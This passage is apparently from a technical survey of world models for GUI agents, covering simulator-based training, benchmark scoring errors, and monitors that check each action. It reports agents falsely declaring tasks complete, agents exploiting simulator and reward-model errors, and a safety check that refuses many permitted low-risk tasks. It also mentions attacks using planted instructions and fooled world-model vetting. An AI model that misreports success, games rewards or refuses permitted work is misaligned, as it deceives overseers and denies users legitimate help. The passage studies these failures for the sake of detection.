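where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. This gives 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The agent should therefore expect the chosen action to turn out 0.85 standard deviations worse than its score when it compares three, and 1.54 worse when it compares ten.

When the actions have equal true values, the agent's expectations are wrong but it loses nothing by its choice. The choice suffers when some predictions are less certain than others. Suppose a familiar button has a true value of 0.6 and the judge scores it exactly, while an unfamiliar button has a true value of 0.3 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar button will outscore the familiar one about 27% of the time. When it does, its average score is about 0.9, three times its true value.

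Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate toward what is typical, and adjusting it more when it is less certain. If τ is the standard deviation of true values across actions and σ that of the error, the adjusted score is

average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (score − average)

If actions are worth 0.4 on average, with a τ of 0.2, the unfamiliar button's score of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.47, and the agent picks the familiar button. This adjustment requires an estimate of σ for each prediction, and the weak confidence signals in the experiment by Tang and colleagues suggest that current world models don't provide a good one.

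The overestimate is smaller when the errors for different candidates are correlated or their true values are far apart. If the world model makes the same mistake for every candidate, the mistake raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected overestimate for three candidates is half as large as with independent errors. It also shrinks as the true values move further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures for some of their simulations. WebDreamer's averaging of scores reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a world model's tendency to predict that every action succeeds.

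Generating more candidates can still help, because one of them is more likely to be right. When Tang and colleagues had their proposer answer twice, the share of steps with a matching candidate rose from 56.1% to 60.8%. The trained judge's share of matching choices rose about half as much, from 50.1% to 52.5%.

The same effect can mislead a tester who tries several world models and reports the best result. On 116 tasks with a success rate near 50%, chance gives each result a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If three world models are equally good and their results are independent, the best result will be almost 4 points too high on average. The error is smaller when all three attempt the same tasks, but the tester should still rerun the best one before reporting its score.

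### When the benchmark's verdict is wrong

A comparison of success rates also depends on the program that decides whether each task is complete. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

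An estimated 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a plausible range of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs, the agent had completed the task but the checker marked it as failed. In seven others, the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Task completed but rejected | Task broken | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
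| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still failed the check. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, a CAPTCHA stopped one agent's search for a restaurant.

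These rates are uncertain for individual benchmarks. The two groups of human reviewers gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the runs they reviewed, which included the hardest cases. Dong and colleagues did not check runs that the benchmarks had scored as successes, so their results can't show how often a benchmark accepts a task that the agent did not complete.

If a checker wrongly rejects a share f of the runs it scores as failures, and accepts no bad ones, the true success rate is

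s + f(1 − s)

where s is the reported rate. With the audit's overall figure of 10.7% for f, a reported 40% would really be about 46%. When f is the same for both agents, their difference shrinks only slightly, from 10 points to about 9.

Checker errors are more serious when they affect one agent more than the other. Lookahead could cause this if it leads an agent to solve tasks in ways the checker doesn't expect. On VisualWebArena, WAC led the reactive agent by four tasks, and the reactive agent failed about 180. If 13% of those failures were actually successes, as in the audit's small sample, the checker would have wrongly rejected about 23 runs. Wrongly rejecting four more runs from one agent than from the other would be enough to produce WAC's whole lead or hide one of the same size.

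A tester can guard against this without reviewing every run. When two versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their verdicts differ affect the gap between their scores. A person can review both runs of each such task without knowing which version used the world model. Reviewing a smaller random sample of the remaining tasks would show whether the checker also hides real differences by giving both versions the same verdict.

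## Testing agents trained in a simulated interface

An agent that makes no predictions when it acts may still have been trained on screens predicted by a world model. The agent can learn the world model's errors during that training, and switching the world model off afterwards doesn't remove them.

### Why developers use a simulator

An agent in training makes thousands of attempts, and many go wrong. On live websites, it may buy things, change accounts or submit forms by mistake, as Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynaWeb*. Pages also change between attempts or fail to load. Training works best when the software can be reset and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, but *ScaleWoB* (2026) notes that both are scarce for real apps.

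Privacy is another reason to use a simulator. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AppDeltaWorld*, built one for phones partly because recordings from apps with sensitive data are hard to obtain. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoGUIWorld*, note that specialised desktop programs take work to install and may require licences and accounts.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, gives a different reason: its simulator can produce rare conditions on request, such as a service that fails now and then or a search that returns only part of the answer.

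### One round of training

In DynaWeb, a round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task and a starting page from a recording of real browsing. The page may come from the middle of the recording.
2. The agent reads the page's accessibility tree and chooses an action.
3. The world model predicts what the action changes and produces the next page.
4. The agent continues from the predicted page, for up to five steps in total.
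5. A reward model decides from the predicted pages whether the agent completed the task, and gives 1 or 0.
6. The training algorithm makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The last step compares several attempts at the same task. A common rule gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

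Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the kettle search. In the first, it types into the full search box. In the second, it clears the box first, and in the other two it opens the wrong category. In the real shop, the rewards would be 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages about −0.6, 1.7, −0.6 and −0.6. If the simulator ignores the leftover text, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces typing into a full box as strongly as clearing it first. In lookahead, the same error would spoil one search, but in training it affects every later search the agent makes.

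### Results on real software

Ding and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter agent that had already learned from recordings of web browsing. They trained GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the world model, and replaced half of the simulated attempts with real recordings. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed after training. The WebVoyager benchmark uses live websites.

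| World model during training | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b without extra training | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b trained on web transitions | 31.0% | 35.4% |

The starting agent's WebVoyager figure is the average of its scores on 13 sites. On those sites, practice with the untrained world model made almost no difference.

Agents that practised only on simulated attempts ended up worse than the starting agent, while agents whose practice was about 40% real recordings ended up much better. Adding more real recordings helped little. To find out how much the simulated attempts contribute, a tester would also need to train an agent in the same way on the real recordings alone.

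Xu and colleagues tested that kind of mixture more directly. In their system, one agent operates phone screens predicted by a simulator, and another learns to imitate the attempts that pass a filter. Only about one attempt in ten passed. In the others, the simulator's predictions strayed from the task and led the agent in loops, the screens got worse as the attempt went on, or the agent ran out of steps. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 33,133 examples from the accepted attempts and 83,597 from public datasets. The next table shows average progress through the recorded phone tasks in AndroidLens.

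| Training data | Step-by-step instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 23.3% |
| Simulated only | 33.8% | 22.2% |
| Public only | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| Public and simulated | 46.6% | 33.1% |

Simulated examples alone made the agent slightly worse, but combining them with the public data made it better. Some of that benefit may come from having more examples. The researchers used only a tenth of one public dataset, so a fair comparison would replace the simulated examples with the same number of additional public ones.

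In live tests, the agent's task completion rate rose after training on both simulator and public data, from 9.4% to 14.9% on MobileWorld, which uses real Android apps, and from 10.2% to 14.1% on MobileGym, a phone environment that runs as code. These tests compare the trained agent only with the untrained one, so they don't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the public data.

AutoGUIWorld creates synthetic recordings of GUI tasks without running an agent. A planner writes out all the actions for a task in advance, along with their intended effects, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 draws each resulting screen. An agent then learns to imitate these recordings. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 79,266 such examples and tested it on real software.

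| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard, without Lean | 14.0% | 32.2% |

The first two scores include partial credit. On ScienceBoard, the agent completed 46 of 143 tasks instead of 20. Of the 26 additional successes, 18 were in two programs, a graphing calculator and a molecule viewer.

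The agent's accuracy at locating buttons and text in professional software rose from 31.7% to 57.1%. That alone could explain much of its improvement, so the gains don't show that it learned how software responds to actions. A tester could check this by training another agent on the same screens, presented as unconnected single steps. For the phone agent from AppDeltaWorld, by contrast, click accuracy on step-by-step instructions was already 91.8% and rose only to 95.9%, while accuracy on steps where it should wait rose from 14.2% to 73.0%.

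Yang and colleagues also trained the same base model on about 350,000 examples from human demonstrations. It scored lower on all four benchmarks, with 16.8% on ScienceBoard. However, only this version reasoned before each action, so the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers phones, websites and desktops in text form, but the Qwen team used it to train agents that call software tools, search the web or carry out office workflows, rather than agents that operate those interfaces. On Tool Decathlon, a test of tool use, training in the ordinary simulation lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate rose to 36.1% when the simulator also received instructions about which errors to return, what to withhold and what state a finished task should leave behind.

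A search agent that practised in invented worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts into tables. The same model reached 45.6 after practising with a live search engine. Simulated practice can match real practice for some tasks, but this is weak evidence about operating an interface. Another benchmark, MCPMark, has two parts in which agents control a browser. After the agent trained with the added instructions, its success rate stayed at 0% on one part and rose from 33.3% to 38.1% on the other.

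### When the simulator is too easy

In AutoGUIWorld's training data, none of the 2,168 Ubuntu recordings ends in failure, and fewer than 1% of the Windows and macOS recordings do. No recording contains an obstacle that the agent has to clear before it can proceed, and the instructions for drawing web pages forbid cookie banners and newsletter pop-ups.

The trained agent got worse at Chrome tasks, although 44% of its training examples involved Chrome. Its score on these tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld and from 11.2% to zero on Windows Agent Arena. The lack of pop-ups may have contributed. Another possible cause is that the Chrome examples show only a browser window, while the benchmarks show a whole desktop. Yang and colleagues don't test either explanation.

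The image generator sometimes shows work the agent hasn't done. In one case, the agent only typed the text for a flyer, but the next screen showed the finished design, so the agent never practised the formatting. A checking model flagged 3.0% of the desktop transitions as not matching their actions. Among steps whose action and target were valid, the rate was 0.7% for clicks and between 6% and 8% for typing, scrolling and dragging. The researchers removed the flagged transitions, but the checker had no real next screen for comparison, so it could have missed plausible screens that showed more progress than the action would produce.

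These measurements show that the simulator is too easy, but they don't measure how much this harms the agent. The phone agent from AppDeltaWorld shows the kind of harm to look for. After training, it wrongly reported success in 36.0% of its MobileGym runs, up from 14.1%, and caused unwanted side effects in 19.7%, up from 5.6%. If it also reported success in every run that succeeded, its success reports were right about 28% of the time, compared with 42% before training.

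The filter may have encouraged false reports, because it kept only attempts in which the agent declared the task finished. But the cause is unclear, because 72% of the training data was public and some agents that never used this simulator had similar rates of false reports.

The problem also occurs outside GUIs. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* that plans made in a language model's simulation of the strategy game Diplomacy looked more successful there than they were in the real game engine.

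AppDeltaWorld makes its simulator stricter by keeping a record for each app of which screens each action has led to, and rejecting any action with no recorded result. This prevents the model from generating a page for a button that does nothing, but the simulator may also reject a valid action missing from the record.

### Habits, exploits and drift

An agent may learn habits that suit only the simulator. The Qwen team measured this in search agents, using simulated search results that deliberately left out details. The agent trained on these results learned to open more full pages, rising from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent trained with a live search engine opened fewer, falling from 2.5 to 1.5, because real results often contained enough information. The team intended the extra page-opening, and it didn't prevent a higher score, but it shows how quickly a simulator's quirks can change behaviour.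 The risk for GUI agents is inferred from results like this one.

Exploitation of simulator errors is more serious. If the simulator wrongly shows an action succeeding, the agent receives a reward for it and takes it more often, which triggers the same error again. This problem is well known in other areas of reinforcement learning, but none of these GUI studies isolates it.

One experiment in *AppDeltaWorld* shows why this kind of failure would be easy to miss. The agent tried eight actions for each screen and scored them itself using the predicted results. Its average reward rose from 68 to 76 over 60 updates. Accuracy on recorded actions rose by 1.5 to 5.1 points in four Chinese shopping, travel and delivery apps, so some of the improvement was real. But Xu and colleagues describe these as the apps that improved, and they didn't test this version of the agent on complete live tasks.

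Another experiment replaced the scores with a vote. An attempt received a reward if its predicted screen belonged to the largest group of similar screens among the eight. On average, that group had only 3.3 members. Agreement also doesn't mean the prediction is right. If the simulator shows "Saved" after three different wrong taps, all three could receive a reward.

Drift occurs when the agent reaches screens unlike those in the training data, where the world model is less reliable. DynaWeb provides indirect evidence of this in GUI agents. Training worked best when simulated attempts lasted four or five steps, and Ding and colleagues attribute the worse results from longer attempts to accumulating errors. About 36% of the actions in their data led to a new page, and the world model got about 12% of those pages completely wrong, so it made such an error on about 4.3% of all steps. If errors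 are independent, about 20% of five-step attempts and 36% of ten-step attempts contain at least one. The true figures may be higher because these rates come from recorded actions, and an agent in training also takes actions that nobody recorded.

Short attempts also give the agent little practice at recovering from mistakes it made more than five steps ago, because each attempt starts from a page in a successful recording.

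Another response to drift is to keep training the world model as the agent changes. *WebEvolver* (2025) trains the two together and reports better results on three web benchmarks. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes WebEvolver's world model as a virtual web server on which the agent practices.

### Comparing simulated and real success

To detect these failures, a tester can choose tasks the agent hasn't practised and have it attempt them in both the simulator and the real software at several points during training. If success rises only in the simulator, the agent is learning habits that don't transfer to the real software.

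The gap can come from the simulator's screens or from the reward model. To separate them, the tester can also have the reward model score the real runs. Let S be success in the simulator according to the reward model, R′ success on the real software according to the reward model, and R success on the real software according to a reliable check. Then

S − R = (S − R′) + (R′ − R)

The first difference comes from the simulator and the second from the reward model. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

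| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| S: simulator, reward model | 50% | 80% |
| R′: real software, reward model | 40% | 50% |
| R: real software, reliable check | 35% | 37% |
| Gap, S − R | 15 points | 43 points |

Here the gap grows by 28 points. The simulator accounts for 20 of them. The reward model accounts for the other 8, because the agent has also learned to make failed runs look successful. A constant gap would be less worrying, since it might only mean that the simulator is somewhat easier than the real software.

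None of the GUI projects above reports both simulated and real success rates for the same tasks. Yang and colleagues come closest to tracking real success during training, with scores from six points. ScienceBoard success rose at every point, while OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena scores went up and down before ending at their highest. Their agent never acted in the simulator, so there is no simulated success rate to compare with these scores.

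The test is hardest to run on apps where simulators are most useful, such as banking apps. A test account or the developer's own trial version of the app may be enough. If neither is available, the tester can leave a less sensitive app with similar functions out of training and measure the gap on that app.

### Simulators that run as code

In a learned simulator, a saved item exists only as long as the model keeps drawing it, and GUI-CC found that such items often disappear. The alternative, which Li and colleagues describe, is a world model that a language model writes as a program, so that running code keeps track of the state.

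Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, built environments for agents with a system called WildAWM. A coding agent invents a person and several days of activity, then writes programs that fill databases, websites and local files with those details. The researchers keep an environment only if running its programs twice produces the same state. In one task, the agent has to choose between two surge protectors that differ only in their photographs and put the right one in a shop's basket. The test checks the shop's database to see whether the agent succeeded, rather than relying on an "Added" message on the screen.

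Each task's checking program must also reject the untouched environment, and at least one of six trial attempts must succeed. If all three attempts without hints succeed, the task is too easy and goes back for revision. Of the 341 accepted tasks, Wang and colleagues used 100 for imitation, 208 for reinforcement learning and 33 for testing.

After both kinds of training, the average score on eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 53.4 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 21.8 to 30.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. On OSWorld-Verified, the larger agent improved from 33.2 to 49.2 and the smaller from 18.2 to 22.5. Both agents could also use a command line and call software tools, so the gains may not come from better use of the interface.

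Success in simulation can still differ from success on real software. After imitation alone, the smaller agent's success on WildAWM's own test tasks rose from 0.4% to 21.6%, but its OSWorld-Verified score fell from 18.2 to 17.2. The tasks are different, so these figures don't measure the gap directly, but they show that a better score in the synthetic environment can be a poor guide to performance on real software. Wang and colleagues trained five more versions, each on data made without one of the quality tests. The version trained on data made with all the tests ranked first of the six on WildAWM's own tasks but fourth on OSWorld-Verified.

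The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that overly easy tasks harm training. When the researchers dropped the rule that a task must start out unfinished, the smaller agent succeeded on only 3.1% of WildAWM's tasks. The exact figure is uncertain because there were 33 test tasks, but the drop is large.

The code can still contain a wrong rule. If a simulated shop lets customers order more items than are in stock, an agent can learn to rely on that. Such a mistake is easier to find and fix than an error in a neural network's weights, because a tester can reproduce it and a programmer can correct the rule.

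## Checking the real outcome after each action

An agent can limit the damage from a wrong prediction if it detects the error right away. It saves its prediction before acting, compares the real screen with it afterward, and stops or makes a new plan if they differ. In the kettle search, the agent would predict a page of kettles and get an empty page. The mismatch wouldn't reveal the cause, but it would be a good reason not to continue as planned.

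This takes less work than lookahead, because the agent needs a prediction only for the action it has chosen.

### Repeated clicks and false reports of success

An agent that doesn't check the outcome of each action may keep repeating one that does nothing. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a phone app but taps in the wrong place. The screen stays the same, and the agent keeps tapping the same spot.

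VeriGUI writes down the expected effect of each action and starts the next step by judging whether the new screen shows that effect. To teach this, its developers altered recordings so that the history included an action but the screen had not changed. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct judgement, −0.5 for a false report of failure and −2 for a false report of success.

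On similar altered recordings, the 7-billion-parameter VeriGUI repeated the failed action in 15.6% of cases and chose a correct recovery in 52.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, repeated the action in 23.5% and recovered correctly in 34.1%. GPT-5.1 repeated the action in 11.0% of cases but recovered correctly in 21.9%, so an agent can avoid a loop and still fail to choose a correct recovery. All of these failures leave the screen unchanged. The kettle search leads to a new page that is wrong, and VeriGUI's training did not include such failures.

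Newer desktop agents report success too early more often than they get stuck in loops. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 361 OSWorld tasks. Loops occurred in about 12% of its failed tasks, while 95.5% of failures ended with a false report of success. They then added a completion check that requires visible evidence for every requirement and uses a second call to the model to review that evidence. In one task, the agent had to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. The check rejected its first report because the number was still grey, and its second because the file was unsaved.

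With the check, Sonnet's false reports fell from 105 tasks to 91, but 91.9% of its failed tasks still ended in one. For Gemini 3 Flash, they fell only from 102 to 100. With a limit of 50 actions, Gemini completed 66.0% of tasks without the check and 63.1% with it, perhaps because rejections used up actions it needed elsewhere.

A monitor outside the agent can check for other signs of trouble. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for an agent that falsely reported success in 64 of its 71 failed OSWorld runs. The monitor checks for repeated actions, phrases such as "not working" and unusual screens. It detected 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. It missed failures that ended quickly with a confident report. Its screen predictor doesn't receive the agent's action, so it can recognise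 an unusual screen but not an ordinary one that results from the wrong action.

### The right screen after the wrong action

A login page is normal after a tap on "Sign in", but after a tap on "View order" it may be an attempt to steal a password. A check that receives only the final screen has to give the same answer in both cases.

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (not the Zhang who built VeriGUI), introduced a world model for this problem, called LGWM. Most GUI world models produce text, code or an image, so another model has to decide whether the prediction matches the real screenshot. LGWM predicts an internal representation of the next screen, which a program can compare directly with the representation of the real one:

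1. An encoder divides the current screenshot into 512 patches and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. A predictor receives these vectors and the action, including the position of any tap, and produces 512 vectors for the next screen, ẑ.
3. After the action, the encoder converts the real next screenshot in the same way, giving z.
4. The program calculates how far the two differ:

score = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)

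The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction, so a low score means a good match. The agent can stop if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

LGWM learned from 1.85 million recorded transitions on phones and websites, none labelled as attacks. Its training loss weighted errors in screen patches that changed eight times as heavily as errors elsewhere, which discourages copying the current screen. Its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.618 with the real next screen and 0.245 with the current one.

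### How well LGWM detects wrong transitions

The test, RSWT-Bench, contains 966 transitions built around 222 pairs. In each pair, the same screen asking for a password or other credentials appears twice. Once it is the real result of the recorded action. The other time, the researchers inserted it after an action from an unrelated recording. Any detector that uses only the final screen therefore has an expected AUC of 0.5. (AUC is the AUROC used earlier for ranking actions, here applied to wrong and correct transitions.)

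Two further tests insert harmless screens after the wrong action. One compares the resulting transitions with the real results of the same actions, and the other compares them with genuine login transitions.

| System | Login pairs | Harmless screen vs real result | Harmless screen vs genuine login | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | not given |
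| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.988 | 0.971 | 0.979 | not given |
| LGWM | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.017 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.950 | not given |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.859 | 1.1 seconds |
| gWorld, 8 billion parameters | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.837 | 113 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.844 | not given |
| Code2World | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.859 | 93 seconds |

LGWM gave the wrong transition the higher score in 219 of the 222 pairs. On this main test, its AUC did not differ significantly from those of the three best commercial models. Three people averaged 0.958 on a sample of 40 transitions.

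The general-purpose models judged each transition from the two screens and the action, without a prediction. Gemini 3.7 Flash also compared the screens predicted by gWorld and Code2World with the real ones. It scored 0.995 when it judged the transition directly and 0.885 when it relied on gWorld's prediction. LGWM's main advantage over a strong general-purpose model is speed, which makes it practical to check every step.

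Zhang and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, and an AUC alone doesn't determine either. If the scores for correct and wrong transitions followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.987 would mean detecting about 93% of wrong transitions at a 5% false-alarm rate, or 79% at a 1% rate, but the real rates could be quite different.

False alarms could also be more common in ordinary use than the test suggests. Surprising but harmless transitions, such as a notification arriving or a site changing its layout, are the most likely to trigger one. RSWT-Bench includes genuine transitions of this kind, but none of the three comparisons in the table uses them.

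The wrong transitions may also be unusually easy to detect. The inserted login screen comes from an unrelated recording, so it may belong to a different app, whereas a real attacker would probably imitate the app in use. A classifier given both screens and the action, but no prediction, reached 0.833, so part of the mismatch can be detected without a world model.

Small errors are harder to detect. In the filter panel described earlier, the wrong selection would directly affect only a few of the 512 patches. Even a correct prediction differs noticeably from the real screen, so the error could easily be missed. In a separate test, LGWM made one prediction from the real tap target and another from a wrong one. The prediction from the real target was closer to the real next screen 80% of the time, which is well above chance but much weaker than the result on login screens.

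The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful mismatches from harmless ones. Using the direction of the difference z − ẑ and the action, it reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.513 for the size of the difference alone. However, every harmful example ends on a screen that asks for credentials and the harmless ones don't, so a classifier could score well just by recognising such screens. The general-purpose models scored between 0.512 and 0.614, but they were prompted to judge whether the transition was consistent, not whether it was harmful.

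### When the screen matches but the task has failed

Suppose an agent clicks "Save", expects a message that says "Saved", and receives one. Comparing the expected message with the actual one shows no mismatch, even if the server stored nothing.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested agents on faults like this. They built 519 tasks on copies of websites and ran each one with and without a fault that a competent user could work around. A program checked the server's data to see whether the task was complete. The faults lowered the success rates of six agents that read page code by an average of 22.9 points. On a set of 140 tasks, they lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 points.

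In 504 of the six agents' runs, the website returned a success response without saving the change, and the agents failed 70% of these runs. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false success response and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Across all the faults, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

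To detect this, an agent has to read the result somewhere else, for instance by reloading the order page or reopening the saved file. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that GUI agents often skip this step. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that use software tools. The reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success on one benchmark, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of checking it.

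### Checking before an irreversible action

A check after the action comes too late if the agent has sent money or deleted the only copy of a file. For these actions, the agent needs a warning before it clicks.

In July 2026, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (not the Yu cited earlier) built such a check for phone agents, called *SeerGuard*. It first rejects clearly harmful instructions. Then, before each action, a world model receives the screenshot and the proposed action, predicts the result in text and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", SeerGuard refuses the rest of the task. The world model is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 148,000 examples of screen changes and safety judgements.

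MobileSafetyBench, the benchmark used to test SeerGuard, has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. The instruction is obviously dangerous in 14 of the high-risk tasks. In the other 136, the danger depends on what the agent encounters, such as a note with instructions to buy shares.

The main results combine two kinds of error:

risk-cost score = α · (high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) · (low-risk tasks refused)

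Both terms are shares of tasks, and a lower score is better. With α = 0.8, SeerGuard lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.301 to 0.145. The paper gives scores for several values of α, so the underlying rates can be calculated from them. The share of low-risk tasks completed can be calculated in the same way from a second score. The table shows each rate without and with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
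|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the high-risk completions. The two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks with it, though Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. The training data may contribute to this drop. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and the data labels clicking the checkout button "unsafe". Asking the user to confirm the purchase would be more useful than refusing it.

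On MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings, the model identified 79.4% of the unsafe ones. Its precision was 66.4%, so it also flagged about 41 of the safe recordings (40%). The model judged whole recordings, so the rates for single actions may differ.

A check before the action also relies on the world model's prediction, so an error in that prediction can lead it to approve a harmful action or block a safe one. SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. The comparisons don't include a version that judges each action without predicting its result, so it is unclear how much the predictions contribute.

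These errors matter most when the agent uses the same world model to choose an action and to check it. In the earlier basket example, typing a 2 after the existing 1 orders 12 kettles. A world model that overlooks the 1 predicts an order for two during both the choice and the check, so the agent approves the action. It is safer to type the quantity and compare the real basket with the user's request before placing the order, while the agent can still correct the mistake.

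The check takes about 1.7 seconds per step, which lengthens the gap between the screenshot and the click. Attackers may also try to mislead it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, July 2026), a study of terminal agents, found that attackers could make world models used to vet commands predict outcomes incorrectly.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if wrong transitions are rare. Suppose 1% of transitions are wrong, and a check detects 95% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 transitions:

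- 100 are wrong, and the check flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are correct, and the check flags 495 of them.

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A 50-step task would have about 2.5 false alarms on average. If the agent stopped to warn the user each time, the user would probably start to ignore the warnings or switch the check off.

The same calculation explains why a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases can be misleading. Two-thirds of the alarms from SeerGuard's model were correct on MobileRisk, where half the recordings are unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The CURA monitor judges whole runs, about 20% of which failed. About 61% of its alarms were correct, even though it missed more than half of the failures.

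Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than detecting the last few errors. In the example above, detecting all 100 wrong transitions would raise the share of alarms that are real from 16% to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

A second check can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest running LGWM on every step and using a slower model only for the transitions it flags. If the second check had the same error rates as LGWM and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the transitions flagged by both would be real errors. But an unusual, harmless screen may well mislead both models, so a tester should measure the accuracy of the two checks together.

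The agent's response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Taking another screenshot or reloading a page is usually quick enough to do after every alarm. Before a payment or a deletion, asking the user may be worthwhile even if most alarms are false.
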